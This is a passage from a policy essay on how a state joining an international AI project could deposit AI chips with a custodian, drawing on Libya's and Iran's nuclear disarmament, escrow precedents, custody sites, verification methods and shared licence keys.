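DeSutter called the removal "perhaps the greatest proof" of Libya's commitment, but American officials also pointed to Libya's openness. Reuters' *US says any lifting of sanctions against Libya will depend on dismantling* (2004) reports that John Bolton, the under secretary of state who had negotiated with the IAEA, contrasted that openness with Iran, which he said admitted things only when caught.

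The best single piece of evidence for Libya's good faith is a container of parts for the newer centrifuges, which the authorities missed when they searched the BBC China in October 2003. When it reached Libya in March 2004, Libya reported it to the IAEA and let it be shipped out, though nobody seems to have been asking for it. A government with a secret programme might have kept it. The container was less tempting than it sounds, because Libya had no rotors to go with the parts and knew that investigators were questioning Khan's suppliers, who might have mentioned it.

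Other disclosures could be checked against independent records. The two companies that had sold Libya its uranium ore concentrate confirmed the total. In July 2004 inspectors counted all 6,367 drums and found the number correct, according to a second IAEA report with the same title. But Libya had few documents to support its account, and it said some centrifuge parts it had ordered never arrived. An American official told the Arms Control Association (*IAEA*, 2004) that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the parts might have gone back, or someone else might have them.

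All these disclosures were more convincing because the Americans already knew most of what Libya was telling them. The commission found that American intelligence had an accurate picture of Libya's nuclear equipment, mainly from penetrating Khan's network, and that the Americans had used it to press Libya into admitting more.

American analysts knew much less about Libya's chemical weapons, and Libya was less honest about them. The analysts had estimated that it had made at most about 100 tonnes of mustard agent. Libya declared about 24 tonnes in 2004. After Gaddafi's fall, the new government admitted to chemical munitions that Libya had never declared. Libya seems to have been most honest where it was most likely to be caught lying, though one country's behavior can't establish a rule.

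So how much Libya gave up probably mattered less to Washington than how closely its admissions matched what intelligence services already knew. For a chip deposit, the founding members' own estimate of the entrant's stock therefore matters more than how much the entrant gives up. They should complete that estimate before they see the entrant's declaration, and not reveal which sites they have found. An entrant that doesn't know what they know has to declare everything or risk exposure.

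### The bombing of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and he used his army against it. On 17 March the Security Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorise "all measures necessary" to protect civilians (Kellerhals, *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya*, 2011). American strikes began two days later. AFRICOM's *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* (2011) gave their purpose as enforcing that resolution and preventing a humanitarian catastrophe. Gaddafi was dead by the end of October.

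Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic" (PRI, 2011) and described the American approach as "coaxing the victim with sweet words to disarm itself" (quoted in The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons and the Libyan Intervention*). The same article reports similar criticism of Gaddafi from Iran. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured a nuclear deal would now keep quiet.

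North Korea continued to make this argument. After a later nuclear test, its state news agency spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programmes halfway. In 2018 the government mentioned Libya five times when it threatened to call off a summit with the United States, according to History News Network's *Why North Korea Is Angered by ‘Libya Model’ in Nuclear Talks*.

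The State Department rejected any link between Libya's disarmament and the bombing (Hwang, 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*). It had a good case. Without the uprising and Gaddafi's response to it, the Security Council would have had no reason to act. Libya also probably would not have had a nuclear weapon in 2011 even if it had refused to disarm, since the 1999 estimate, made before Libya lost its suppliers, was that it could have one by 2015. North Korea had rejected the Libyan example long before the bombing and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 (Council on Foreign Relations, 2011), so the events of 2011 gave it a better argument for a policy it already had.

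These replies show that disarmament did not cause the attack, but they don't remove the fear behind North Korea's argument, which is that a state that gives up a weapon has one less way to deter an attack when a quarrel starts over something else. Chemical weapons are a better example than the unfinished bomb. Tobey thinks the dismantling made it harder for Gaddafi to use them against the rebels. Most people would welcome that, but a government considering its own disarmament will notice that it weakened Gaddafi.

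A prospective entrant will also notice how little Gaddafi had been promised. President Bush said Libya would be "far more secure" without such weapons, but that was a prediction rather than a guarantee. By 2011 Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister in 2003, had both left office. France, which drafted the 2011 resolution with Britain, had taken no part in the disarmament talks. Patell and Guest's type-shift problem therefore applies to both sides, because an entrant has at least as much reason to worry about the founding members' next governments as they have to worry about the entrant's.

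### What an entrant would need

An entrant should ask for terms closer to the Lockerbie terms than to the disarmament terms. For example, for every 10,000 chips it handed over, the founding members could grant it a specified right in the project, such as access to its models or a vote on its budget, by a fixed date. If they were late, the entrant could stop handing over chips. This would also make a dispute like the one over Libya's last uranium less likely, because an entrant that had received each reward on time would have less reason to withhold the final batch.

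The fear of being defenceless after the handover is harder to remove. Unlike Libya, a country joining the project could buy replacements. But the founding members may want those in custody too, and in Forethought's plan the founders include most of the countries that control the chip supply. Remote use of the deposited chips helps only until someone cuts the connection, which is most likely in a crisis. The joining country would therefore need a share in the project's defensive tools, such as those that find and repair weaknesses in the country's computer networks, running on machines at home that the custodian could not switch off.

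A state that deposits its chips could not expect the founding members to promise never to use force, because no responsible government would agree to stand aside whatever another state did to its own people. The founding members could more realistically promise not to use the project's AI against a member, and not to use the deposit to win an unrelated dispute. They should put this promise in a treaty that binds later governments and any state that joins afterwards.

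A later government can break a treaty, so the joining country would also want the founding members to have something to lose. In Libya's case, the United States and Britain had risked only their reputations. The founding members could place some of their own chips with the same custodian, as in the mutual deposits that Harack and colleagues imagine.

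## Where the chips would sit and who would control them

The United States stored Libya's centrifuges in a building it controlled, and this caused little trouble because nobody planned to return them. An entrant that wants to keep using its AI chips, or to get them back later, has more reason to care who controls the building. The founding members do too, because a deposit restrains the entrant only as long as the entrant can't take the chips back.

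### Four possible sites

Suppose, as before, that the entrant deposits 60,000 of its 100,000 chips. Whoever controls the site may be able to seize them, switch them off, run workloads on them or inspect them. Each kind of site gives these powers to different people:

| Site | Who could seize the chips | Who could switch them off | Who could run them | Who could inspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
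| A founding member's territory | The host | The host | The host, and the entrant if the host gives it remote access | The host, and the entrant by invitation |
| A neutral state | The neutral government | The neutral government | Whoever the agreement names | Both sides, if the host lets them in |
| A jointly staffed site | The government on whose land it stands | Either side's staff | Users that both sides approve | Both sides, at all times |
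| A sealed site inside the entrant | The entrant, by overpowering the guards | The guards, or the entrant by cutting the power | Nobody, unless the guards allow it | The guards |

If the chips are on a founding member's territory, the entrant has to fear that the host will secretly use them, copy any data on them, or refuse to return them until it gets its way in a trade dispute. The other founding members have less to fear, but a host with 60,000 extra chips would be better placed to leave the joint project and compete with it.

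A neutral state may have no AI programme that could use the chips, but a powerful neighbour might bully it. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive depositor with powerful AI might steal its property back from escrow, though the holder might be able to destroy the property as soon as it noticed the theft. Raiders would need days to load 1,000 tonnes of servers, so the guards would have time to disable most of them. An attack over the network is more worrying, because an intruder who controls the chips remotely doesn't have to move them.

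Joint staffing mainly prevents secret misuse, since neither side can open a server without the other seeing. But each side has to admit technicians who may be spies, and a dispute could stop repairs. The site must also be in some country, and that country could seize it.

The chips could stay at a sealed site inside the entrant, as large data centres would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would also keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, so under the same rule the entrant might have to move some ordinary servers out. The founding members would have to worry about the entrant's army seizing the site. Power, cooling and cables would already be in place, so soldiers could have the chips running within hours. Unless the guards could disable the chips before losing the building, they could only raise the alarm. The entrant would have foreign guards on its soil,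 and some of them might be collecting intelligence.

A jointly staffed site in a neutral state seems the best of these options for chips that stay in use. Harack and colleagues reach a similar view about the neutral data centre they propose, though theirs would serve a different purpose.

### How two rivals could verify one building

That data centre is for checking computations on secret material, so the inspectors and the state that owns the material would both have to trust the building. They could establish that trust in four steps.

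The two sides would begin by agreeing on the hardware, including how the machines connect to each other. They could examine some of it directly, but advanced chips have so many layers that nobody can easily check a finished one for hidden circuits. The two sides may have to make those chips together or accept older, simpler ones that they can verify.

Inspectors would then compare the building with its plans and the equipment with the agreed list. They would be there constantly at first. Later they would return when the owner wanted to replace something, when the other side had a suspicion, and at random.

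The third step is to install sensors. Harack and colleagues suggest ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers, which could detect tampering with a server but not what the server was computing. Power meters need more care because readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip. Totals over longer periods can't leak data in the same way, and they still give a good estimate of how much computing took place.

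Finally, the two sides would create a digital perimeter, a boundary that data can't cross unnoticed. Harack and colleagues describe four versions:

| Boundary | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The building sends and receives no signals. Couriers bring encrypted files and deliver the keys separately. | Radio waves, sound and staff can still carry information out, and outside monitors lose their live connection. |
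| Network verification | Special hardware records all traffic and sends the inspectors a code for each item. | Someone with physical access could get around it. |
| Cryptographic boundary | A gateway encrypts everything that leaves with keys from both sides. | Both sides have to trust the gateway. |
| Network verification with a cryptographic boundary | The inspectors get the codes, and any stolen copy is unreadable. | There is more equipment to build and verify. |

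Network verification uses codes called cryptographic commitments. A commitment reveals nothing about a file, but if the owner later shows the file to an agreed checking program, the program can use the commitment to confirm that nobody has altered the file.

The cryptographic boundary works like a box with two padlocks. Suppose an entrant's hospital produces a file in the building. The gateway encrypts it with the entrant's key and then with the founding members' key. The founding members remove their layer and pass the file, still encrypted with the entrant's key, to the entrant to unlock. They never read the file, but the hospital can't read it until they cooperate. Harack and colleagues also mention a version with a third set of keys for a neutral party.

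No perimeter can stop all information from leaking. A user could hide a message in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like rounding error, and inspectors who saw every outgoing file would still miss it. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend combining a perimeter with other checks.

### What changes when the site holds a deposit

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that states build small trusted clusters for checking computations, which rivals can secure together. The entrant's deposit would be much larger, filling about 7,500 servers and drawing around 60 megawatts. Inspectors would have far more equipment to check, and each of the frequent repairs would be a chance to bring in something forbidden.

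An air gap might suit a checking site, which could wait for couriers to carry data in and out. Banks and hospitals that use the chips remotely all day need a network connection, so deposited chips that stay in use need one of the weaker boundaries.

The host would also become more powerful. Harack and colleagues think that hosting a checking site gives a country little influence, and that having several sites in different countries would remove even that. But a host holding deposited chips could threaten to cut off computing that the entrant needs every day. Splitting the chips among three countries would weaken this threat. It would also limit what a dishonest host could do, since a run that takes 48 days on 60,000 chips would take 143 days on 20,000. However, it would require finding and guarding three buildings.

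Each side at a checking site might reserve the right to wipe or destroy any device with a memory, in case someone attacks the building to steal secrets. Chips held as a deposit need a different rule for each side. The entrant can safely have this right, because destroying its own chips would only impose the penalty on itself. If the founding members had it too, one false alarm could destroy $1.9 billion of the entrant's property. The founding members probably need only the power to switch the chips off quickly, with a slower procedure for forfeiture.

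### Remote use and the hidden rival programme

The entrant loses much less money by leaving its chips in custody indefinitely if it can use them remotely. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The entrant's older chips would earn less, but few governments would leave them switched off for years if they could avoid it.

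The custodian has to allow ordinary work on the chips but block frontier training, so that the entrant can't continue its rival programme abroad. It should preferably do this without reading the entrant's sensitive data, such as medical records.

One promising method restricts the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model can answer questions on a few chips with a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The custodian could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, and it wouldn't have to see the entrant's code.

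A single group of 128 H100s would need about 61 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but only 223 days for one of 10^24. The method therefore works well against the largest runs but badly against small ones. It also doesn't stop the entrant from running finished models as research assistants. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with plenty of compute could use such assistants to find better training methods and then apply them on the chips it kept at home.

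The custodian could also try to recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has done this with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that accuracy, the software would still misclassify about fifty jobs a day at a site that ran 1,000. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works against users who disguise their training.

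A third approach is compute accounting. The entrant keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on trusted machines to see whether the register is accurate. They then check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, 60,000 chips provide 5.4 million chip-days, and how much of that the inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the run they want to rule out:

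| Run to rule out | Chip-days it needs | Unexplained share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2.9 million | 53 percent |
| 10^25 operations | 290,000 | 5.3 percent |
| 10^24 operations | 29,000 | 0.53 percent |

A fairly imprecise register is good enough for the largest runs, but for runs of 10^24 operations, a few broken servers or mislabelled jobs could hide a violation.

The entrant will worry about its own secrets. H100s offer confidential computing, security features that let both sides approve a program and then run it on data that neither can see. Harack and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the chips might defeat these features, and a custodian would have that access. For disputes that software can't settle, they suggest human assessors who examine the evidence inside the building and report only yes or no. In extreme cases, the assessors might have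 to live in isolation for years afterward because they would remember what they had seen.

Such checks are easier in custody than in the entrant's own buildings. For example, Ansari notes that H100s already count the operations they perform, but that a hostile owner could probably tamper with these counters through the chip's built-in software. If the custodian manages that software, the entrant has far fewer chances to tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

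### When the founding members run the chips

The joint project could run the chips instead of the entrant. The founding members would then gain the compute that the entrant lost, so the deposit might no longer reassure anyone.

It would reassure the founding members, whose concern is what the entrant can do without the chips. Whether it strengthens them much depends on how large the project already is. The following figures are invented:

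| Joint project's own chips | Its advantage over the entrant before the deposit | With the deposit sealed | With the deposit lent to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The large project gains most of its extra advantage from the entrant losing the chips, and little from using them itself. Using them matters a great deal to the small project, so the entrant would be right to ask whether the founding members wanted a sign of good faith or just more chips.

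The entrant could reasonably insist that the project use the deposited chips only for jobs that both sides approve, such as safety tests or building tools to defend members' computer networks. This restriction would also make the founding members' motives easier to judge, because members who wanted only reassurance should accept it with little complaint.

States outside the project would see a loan as strengthening a powerful bloc, even if it settled suspicions among the members. If the founding members also want to reassure outsiders, they should leave the chips sealed or let the entrant use them.

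### Sharing control through keys

In addition to guards at the building, the chips could require a digital licence that expires every week or so. Harack and colleagues consider three ways to issue these licences. If the entrant issues its own while inspectors watch, the founding members learn of a violation but can't stop it. If the founding members issue them, they can shut down the chips that the entrant's economy depends on whenever they like. The third option is to divide the power to issue licences among several key holders.

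If control of the chips is divided among five keys and every licence must be signed with all five, each key holder has a veto. An enemy could also stop the chips for good by destroying one building where a key is kept. Requiring only three signatures avoids both problems.

Suppose the founding members hold two of the five keys, the entrant one, and two neutral states one each. The founding members can't cut off the entrant on their own, because the other three holders can still renew the licence, but they can if they persuade one neutral state to join them. This seems a fair balance if the neutral states are independent. If one of them relies on a founding member for its defence, the entrant has much less protection.

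Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. But shared control is slower. If the founding members discover a forbidden training run in progress, they may have to wait until the licence expires, so the length of the licence should depend on how much a cheat could achieve in that time. In one week, 60,000 chips could complete about 15 percent of a run of 10^26 operations, or fourteen whole runs of 10^24.

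### Could locks replace the move?

If a licence can stop the chips anywhere, the entrant might as well keep them at home. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a strong version, with a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a separate processor that checks what the chip does. This device could confirm roughly where a chip is or stop it from joining a training run above an agreed size, without revealing the owner's data.

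The technology is not ready. Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. These include reliable operation counters inside the chip and built-in limits on its use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Most of the chips an entrant owns today would be obsolete by then. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about an external device that engineers could add to existing chips, and thought it could be ready in under two years.

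An entrant would also have to trust that its rivals hadn't built a secret switch into the lock. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest several safeguards. Rival states could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. They could also fit two security processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if the outputs differ. Or each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them as strong as possible. Any of these would require chip companies to let others inspect valuable trade secrets.

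Ansari argues that the locks needn't be unbreakable as long as breaking them leaves evidence, which is roughly the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear material. This works only if inspectors find the evidence before the entrant can finish a forbidden run, so the founding members would need frequent inspections or an automatic alarm.

For now, locks are more useful as an addition to custody than as a replacement. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, which disables a chip unless the chip can confirm that it is near an approved server. A chip with this lock would be of little use to a thief who carried it out of the building, or to a host that moved it into its own data centre.

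### Who controls data centres abroad

States already keep valuable chips on each other's territory, though for business and not as a deposit. The best-known example is in the United Arab Emirates, where the US and Emirati governments unveiled the first part of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, SemiAnalysis expected American cloud companies to use G42's chips as well.

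The UAE controls the land, the power and the buildings, while Washington influences which chips arrive and who may use them. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes a voluntary American programme that approves data centre operators in advance if they meet strict conditions. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* reports that the United States also let the UAE government and approved Emirati companies buy chips without a separate licence each time. In return, Emirati money went into American data centres. Each side could therefore withhold something if the other broke the deal. This is a cruder form of the mutual deposits that an entrant might want.

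American export controls apply to a controlled chip for as long as it exists, even after it is sold, and a foreign operator can be liable even when a tenant is at fault, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). An entrant that deposited Nvidia chips in a neutral state would therefore still be subject to American law. If the United States were a founding member, this would give it extra leverage over the deposited chips, regardless of what the keys allowed. If it were outside the project, as in the plan for bridge powers by Abecassis and colleagues, it could interfere with the custodian despite not being a member.

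Governments can also reach a data centre through the company that runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18 percent of them. Those projects account for 48 percent of the total investment, or 56 percent if only AI projects count. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for over a third of the investment. Both the United States and China have laws that can force their companies to hand over data held abroad. If a custodian hired an American or Chinese cloud company to run its site, that company's government would have a legal way to obtain data from it.

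Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim to jurisdiction gives a government real control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates. A host government can send police to the building, while a foreign government has to threaten fines or withhold new chips and software. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that hosts can also require companies to take local partners and store data locally. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close allies may have laws that compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates.

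The Gulf also shows the risk from a hostile third country. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

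By September the UAE was revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's article of the same title says the campus is now likely to become a network of sites across the country, and that builders are considering putting some of it underground. A custodian should expect the same threat of attack, especially if the joint project uses the deposited chips, because a host's neutrality can't guarantee that nobody will bomb them, even if it promises not to seize them.

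### Finding a secure building with enough power

The chips may lose their value before a site to run 60,000 of them is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, leaving aside delays from the war, and 24 months in the United States. Most of the ten countries they studied need two to three years. The wait for a grid connection can reach ten years in the Netherlands and seven in Germany, both founding members in Forethought's plan. On-site gas turbines can avoid that wait, but buying them usually takes one to two years.

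Voters in a neutral host country may also object. Brookings reports that some American counties have temporarily banned new data centres because of worries about electricity, water and land. The host government would have to justify to its voters a site that uses a lot of power, serves foreigners, brings few jobs and may be attacked by drones.

The custodian could convert an existing data centre, although inspecting all of an old building may take up much of the time saved by not building a new one. A warehouse would be easier, because switched-off chips need guards, seals, cameras and dry air, but hardly any electricity. The entrant could hand the chips over within weeks while the custodian prepared a proper site. The founding members would need to set a deadline for that site, because otherwise chips meant to be stored temporarily could stay in the warehouse until they were worthless.

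Securing the site may take even longer than supplying it with power. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with good hackers, and that fixing this will take years of intense effort. A custody site would be a more attractive target than most, since it would hold one state's data under another's observation. Until its security improves, the entrant should use the site only for work it could bear to have stolen, and keep its military and intelligence computing at home.

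Some checks need no new technology. Baker and colleagues list three that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A few dozen technicians from several countries would find it hard to keep a large forbidden run secret for weeks. How much this helps depends on how many of them a cheat would need to recruit and whether their governments would protect them if they talked.

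### The sovereignty objection

Even with a perfect building, many governments would object that no independent state should let foreigners decide whether its computers work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a practical reason beyond pride. A state can store oil for an emergency, but it can't store AI services, and a foreign supplier might cut them off in a crisis, when the state's armed forces need them most.

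One reply is that many states already depend on foreigners. If an American company runs a country's largest data centre, moving some chips to a neutral custodian might even make the country more independent. This argument works for some entrants, but many governments are building data centres at home precisely to escape such dependence. It also works poorly for China, where Chinese companies run most of the infrastructure.

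States have also pooled things they considered vital. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put industries essential for war under common rules. However, each member's mines and steelworks stayed on its own soil, so the precedent is closer to keeping chips at a sealed site inside the entrant than to shipping them abroad.

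The most convincing reply is to make everyone vulnerable. Harack and colleagues compare mutual control of licences to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts that the other could hurt it. For this to work, the founding members must deposit a similar share of their chips to the entrant's. Suppose the entrant deposits 60,000 of its 100,000 chips, and the founding members own 500,000. If they also deposit 60,000, they put 12 percent of their compute at risk while the entrant risks 60 percent. To match the entrant's share, they would have to deposit 300,000.

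Few founding members would agree to that at first, and they might fairly say that the entrant is the one asking to join. They could still risk more than they do under the usual terms of membership. For instance, they could let the entrant keep enough chips at home for its hospitals and defence, in sealed groups too small for frontier training, and deposit some of their own chips under the same keys. An entrant that refused even those terms might be hiding a rival programme, or it might have hostile neighbours that the founding members don't have.

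## When the chips would be returned or forfeited

Even a well-guarded site needs rules for when the chips can leave. Patell and Guest see three practical problems with holding a state's property in escrow: when to release it, how to keep the deposit large enough to matter, and how to stop a powerful depositor from taking it back by force. They had the United States in mind as the depositor. An entrant weaker than the founding members is unlikely to seize its AI chips from the custodian, but it has good reason to fear never getting them back.

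### What changes when the depositor is weak

Remote use, described earlier, removes the need for a release date. Patell and Guest's alternative is to return the chips a fixed time after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI. Its rivals could use that time to negotiate or catch up.

The founding members need the deposit for as long as the chips could support a rival programme, a period that ends as the chips age. They don't need time to catch up, because the entrant is behind them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such an agreement end after five years, and that its parties use the time to set up an organisation to judge whether the conditions for relaxing the limits have been met. If chip prices fell by a third each year, a $1.9 billion deposit would be worth about $250 million after five years. An entrant that waited that long before cheating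 would get back old hardware, though it would keep what it had learned from the project.

Patell and Guest suggest keeping the deposit large enough by increasing it as the depositor's economy grows, or by choosing something that AI can't make plentiful, such as historical artefacts. Monthly top-ups of new chips already do the first of these. A national museum's best pieces would be painful to lose, but depositing them would not reduce the depositor's computing capacity.

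The proposed partial answer to theft is to have the custodian destroy the deposit, which would force an aggressor to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time. This gives the founding members more protection than they need against a weak entrant, but it gives the entrant none, because the founding members wouldn't have to attack anyone. They could pressure the custodian not to return the chips.

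### Iran gives up uranium and loses the benefit

Iran made a similar transfer under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal of July 2015, in which it accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal let it keep only 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power stations. On 28 December 2015 a ship took more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. Iran received natural uranium in exchange, some of which Kazakhstan supplied and Norway helped to pay for.

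Because this was a swap rather than a deposit, Iran received something in exchange for its uranium, and nobody would have to decide later whether to give the uranium back. But a swap also leaves nothing to return if the other side breaks the wider agreement. When President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, Iran lost much of what it had shipped the uranium for.

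Iran still had centrifuges and natural uranium, and it used them to make more enriched uranium. It passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, in April 2021. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, according to the IAEA estimate in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons.

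A guarantee of return might have led to a milder response, because a state with no agreed remedy will choose one itself. If Russia had held the 11 tonnes in escrow, Iran could have demanded them back in 2018, and everyone would have known in advance how far its retaliation would go. The returned material would have been reactor-grade uranium, which is much less dangerous than what Iran went on to make. However, Iran might have enriched to 60 percent anyway, and the United States would have pressed Russia hard to keep the shipment.

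### Snapback

The other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an agreed remedy if Iran didn't comply. Security Council Resolution 2231, which lifted the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran, also contained a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

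The procedure reversed the usual effect of the veto. A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect a friend from sanctions, but here Russia and China would have needed a resolution to protect Iran, and Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed it. Patell and Guest cite snapback as a precedent for automatic punishment. They also point out that if anyone can halt such a process, a powerful offender might use that power to escape punishment, but if no one can, a false alarm could do enormous damage.

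In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use snapback, but most of the Security Council replied that it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China, both large trading partners of Iran, refused to recognise them. The procedure could prevent a veto but couldn't make either country enforce the sanctions.

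Iran had no equivalent. It could complain to a joint commission and eventually stop keeping its own promises, but it could not automatically impose anything on a country that withdrew.

### The 2026 talks

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before snapback took effect, and attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April. On 18 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline (Xinhua, *Iran reviewing U.S. points, to convey views upon review's conclusion*, 2026).

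The draft memorandum, as American officials read it to journalists, required Iran at a minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). A president can quickly cancel a waiver, but Iran can't easily reverse dilution, especially now that its known enrichment plants are destroyed or badly damaged. The United States would therefore have kept its leverage after Iran gave up its own.

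The United States and Iran soon disagreed about the terms of their agreement. On 22 June Vice President Vance announced that Iran would let IAEA inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026). The same day, an Iranian spokesman denied any new commitment, according to PressTV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). Two weeks later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, objected that paragraph 13 ruled out talks on a final deal while threats continued, according to Poladova's *No final deal talks without respect for commitments, Araghchi says* (2026).

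Russia and Kazakhstan have both offered to take Iran's uranium. Washington has objected to Russia or China as custodian, presumably because either might give it back or use it as leverage. Kazakhstan looked like a better compromise because it had itself sent uranium abroad in 1994 and had no quarrel with either side. In June, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* described it as a possible third-party custodian.

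But Iran now rejects every custodian. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60 percent stockpile but not to send it abroad. He said fighting had resumed 15 days after the June memorandum, and asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later. The United States was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment. By 21 November the talks had stalled, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

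Nobody outside Iran can confirm what there is to hand over. Inspectors have not been allowed into the bombed sites since June 2025, and the IAEA has lost track of the stockpile, as the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in a statement quoted in Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

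Finding a neutral site is therefore the smaller part of the problem. In Iran's case, both sides want a guarantee about what happens after the uranium has left, and neither trusts the other to provide one. A country that joined the project and sent 60,000 chips abroad would be in Iran's position if the founding members stopped sharing the project's results, so it should ask for the rules on returning the chips before it asks who will guard them.

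### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA already has written rules for releasing valuable material held in another country. Its fuel bank at the Ulba plant, where Project Sapphire began, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel one large power reactor. The agency's board approved the bank in 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank is meant for states whose normal supply fails for reasons other than a technical or commercial dispute, so that they don't feel they have to build their own enrichment plants.

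The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan guards it. A state that wants some applies to the agency's director general, who checks the request against conditions that the board set in advance. The state must have lost its supply and be unable to buy a replacement elsewhere. It must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the agency must have no unresolved concern that the state has diverted any. The state also pays the market price beforehand, which lets the agency refill the bank.

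The board does not vote on individual requests, so a member that dislikes the applicant cannot veto a release directly, but it can block one by keeping a safeguards complaint against the applicant open. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China before it could count on getting the uranium out.

No state is known to have drawn on the bank, so no angry government has challenged these rules. They were also easier to agree on than rules for deposited chips would be, because a refusal would mean the bank declining to sell its own uranium, not declining to return the applicant's property. The bank's approach would still be useful for chips, because the founding members and the entrant could set the conditions while they were on good terms and leave an official only to check whether they had been met.

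### The security account of 1981

The Algiers Accords were an agreement between two governments that had little trust in each other. In January 1981 Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither wanted to move first. With Algeria as mediator, the United States transferred almost $8 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England could release the money under the agreed terms. Most of it repaid Iran's debts or was set aside for disputed ones, and Iran received about $2.9 billion.

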